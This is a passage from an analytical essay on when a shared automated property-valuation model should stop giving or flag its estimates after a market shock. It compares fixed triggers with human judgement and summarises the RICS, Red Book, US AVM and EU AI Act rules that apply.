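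Although clients can't influence an AVM's yield through informal conversation, a manager can lower its confidence threshold or add a percentage to its output, as Zillow's managers allegedly did. Software can log such changes automatically, so an auditor could see who lowered the threshold and when. This is harder to establish when a client influences a human valuer in a conversation about a draft valuation.

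Lenders using an AVM have mixed incentives. They lose money on bad loans, so they have more reason to be careful than a supplier that is paid for each estimate. But staff whose bonuses depend on the number of loans may prefer a model that keeps producing estimates. So nobody whose pay depends on the model being on should be able to switch it back on. The FCA's rule has a similar safeguard, because reopening requires the agreement of the depositary, whose role is to protect investors.

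### When one model serves everyone

If ten lenders in the town use ten surveyors, some will stop valuing terraced houses in the first week of a shock and others in the fourth, so a borrower turned away by one lender can try another. If all ten lenders use the same model, they will all stop valuing terraced houses on the same morning. Suppose that leaves 1,000 applications waiting and the local surveyors can visit 100 houses a week. The last borrower would wait ten weeks, and some sales would collapse before then.

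The valuers came close to this in March 2020, when they adopted the same clause within days. HCR Law's *What effect will the RICS alert have on the real estate market* predicted "a stand-off", with lenders unwilling to rely on valuations that carried the clause and putting new business on hold. This was too pessimistic for ordinary mortgages, since many lenders turned to automated valuation models (AVMs) instead. Lenders would not have that alternative if the AVM they shared had stopped giving estimates.

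Keeping a shared model running has its own danger, because its errors also affect every lender at once. If it overvalues all 1,000 houses by £40,000, ten lenders that each believe they have spread their risk will have made the same mistake. Among ten independent valuers, a few would probably have lowered their valuations early, and so warned the others. A lender that uses a popular model should therefore want estimates from a different method too, even if that method is slightly less accurate in normal times.

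Withholding an estimate can also send people to a worse one. In the earlier comparison, the model scored 0.0164 after the shock, and a surveyor who could remove half the bias scored 0.0099. A guess that is typically 20% out scores 0.04. If a share $s$ of users would guess and the rest would hire the surveyor, withholding the estimate does less harm only when

$$0.0099(1-s) + 0.04s < 0.0164, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s < 0.22 \text{ (approximately)}.$$

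So if more than about 22% of users would fall back on a guess, or on a website that is no better, giving the estimate with a warning does less harm than withholding it. A lender can find out what its own staff do when the model returns nothing. The developer of a general chatbot usually can't, because the user closes the window. That is a good reason to let the lender decide where there is one, and to have a chatbot give a flagged estimate more readily than a lender's AVM would.

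### Triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger is a rule such as "stop using the model if no similar house has sold for a month". It works quickly, an operator can test it on past data, and it is harder to argue with than a valuer's opinion. Judgement tends to be slow in a crisis, and last month's figure tends to stay in place if nobody has to make a decision. Crosby and colleagues cite an earlier study of monthly valuations in October 1998, when Russia's debt default had disrupted markets. Valuers left more than 80% of the figures unchanged, compared with an average of 69%.

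The number in the rule is hard to choose. If sales arrive at random and four similar houses sell in an average month, about 2% of ordinary months will have no sales. The rule would then stop the model needlessly about once every four and a half years, which is tolerable. If only two similar houses sell in an average month, about 13.5% of ordinary months will have no sales, and the model would stop needlessly every seven months or so. One rule for the whole country would therefore stop the model too often in villages or too late in cities. It would also miss a shock that moved prices without stopping sales, and valuations seem to be least accurate then, judging by MSCI's figures.

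People can use judgement to deal with causes that nobody anticipated, such as a cap on ground rents. Judgement is best used to correct a trigger rather than replace one. The FCA's 20% rule works this way, and a lender could copy it. After a month without sales, the lender's AVM would switch to flagged estimates and its loan limits would fall. Anyone on duty could impose stricter limits, but relaxing them would require a written reason and the agreement of two people, one of them from outside the lending team.

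### Saying in advance what would end it

The clause RICS suggested in March 2020 included no conditions for dropping it. By 18 May, RICS had published a list of points for the forum to consider, including whether enough sales had been agreed since the restrictions began, whether buyers could borrow, whether tenants were paying rent, and whether valuers could inspect the property. RICS gave no figure for "enough", and the points could carry different weight for different properties.

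Stating the conditions at the start lets users plan, and the people who set the conditions don't yet know whom they will favor. A lender that decides in March to require 45 new sales can't easily settle for ten in June because business is slow. The warning is also less likely to stay in place through neglect.

The main argument against setting the condition for resuming when estimates stop is that the first days of a shock are a bad time to decide what recovery will look like. In March 2020, "the end of lockdown" would have seemed a sensible condition. It would have kept the warning on warehouses too long and brought it back for the second lockdown, when the forum saw no general need for it. A condition based on sales has another problem. If most lenders share a model and stop lending when it stops, there may never be enough sales to restart it.

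For these reasons, the operator should be able to change the conditions, but it should still set them. It could set a test and a review date when it stops the model, and publish its reasons if it later changes the test. If there haven't been enough sales by the review date, it could pay surveyors to value a sample of houses or collect offers from failed purchases. A pause can last years when the repair is a new model, as the New York Fed's two-year suspension of its GDP estimate shows.

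Resuming can also be gradual. RICS observed that markets can be disrupted suddenly but usually recover more slowly, and advised against lifting every declaration at once. The FCA lets a manager keep a fund closed long enough to rebuild its cash. A shared valuation model would have a queue of delayed cases on its first day back and few new sales to base its estimates on. It could begin with ordinary terraces and small loans while surveyors continued to handle the rest.

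### What the current rules require

None of the four main sets of rules that bear on AI valuations requires a system to withhold an estimate because its market has changed.

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the RICS standard on AI, comes closest to answering this question. Its requirements have applied to RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. If an AI system's output materially affects a surveyor's service, a named surveyor must take responsibility for using it and put in writing whether it is reliable enough for its purpose. The surveyor must also list any concerns, the reasons for them and whether anything could reduce them. If the output can't reasonably be used, the firm must tell the client in writing and explain why.

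This duty to judge and disclose falls on the surveyor, so the software can go on producing figures. The duty is weaker for software that produces many estimates, where firms must check random samples at regular intervals but don't have to assess each estimate. In the stopped market, estimates for a sample of 20 terraced houses would look normal beside the old sales. Random checks are good at finding occasional faults, but a checker needs newer evidence to see a fault that affects every estimate equally. The standard also hasn't settled who pays for mistakes. RICS's *Valuation PGP July 2026 Meeting report* (2026) records that members of its valuation panel still wanted practical guidance on professional liability.

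The current International Valuation Standards, which the Red Book applies, took effect on 31 January 2025. Elder and Fothergill (2024), in *New Red Book aims to ensure global quality of valuation*, explain that valuers who use a complex or proprietary model must use their judgement to ensure it suits the purpose. Under the Red Book, the output of an automated valuation model (AVM) or AI system counts as a written valuation only if a valuer has also applied professional judgement to it. This rule governs what the figure may be called, so a lender can still use an AVM's figure that no valuer has seen, as long as it doesn't present the figure as a Red Book valuation.

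Six US agencies, including the housing finance regulator FHFA, jointly adopted the rule in FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), which took effect on 1 October 2025. The rule covers models that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). Compliance Alliance's *Quality control standards for automated valuation models* lists the rule's five aims: to ensure high confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, require random testing, and comply with anti-discrimination law.

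The rule leaves each institution to decide how to meet these aims. Compliance Services Group's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* quotes the agencies' view that a more prescriptive rule could "unduly restrict" how institutions manage risk. The agencies have not told lenders to adopt a stopping rule, but a lender could write one into its policies. This would be sensible, since it is hard to claim a high level of confidence in estimates when nothing has sold for two months.

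The EU's AI Act has stronger provisions, but most of them don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. A model that values only the house is probably outside that category, but a larger system that combines the model's estimate with the borrower's finances might be in it.

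For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the 2024 text requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 14 requires that the person in charge be able to disregard the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An estimate that is £40,000 too high would probably not meet that test. For an ordinary pricing error, the Act therefore requires that somebody be able to stop the system but leaves the decision to them.

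All four sets of rules place most of the responsibility on the firm that supplies or uses the model, and none creates a body like the valuers' forum to pool evidence from the whole market. Trade bodies such as the European AVM Alliance could do this, although their members earn money by supplying estimates, as the forum's members did. Competing suppliers that agreed to stop together might also breach competition law. The valuers' arrangement offers a way to avoid this, since a forum can publish its evidence and its view while each firm decides for itself.
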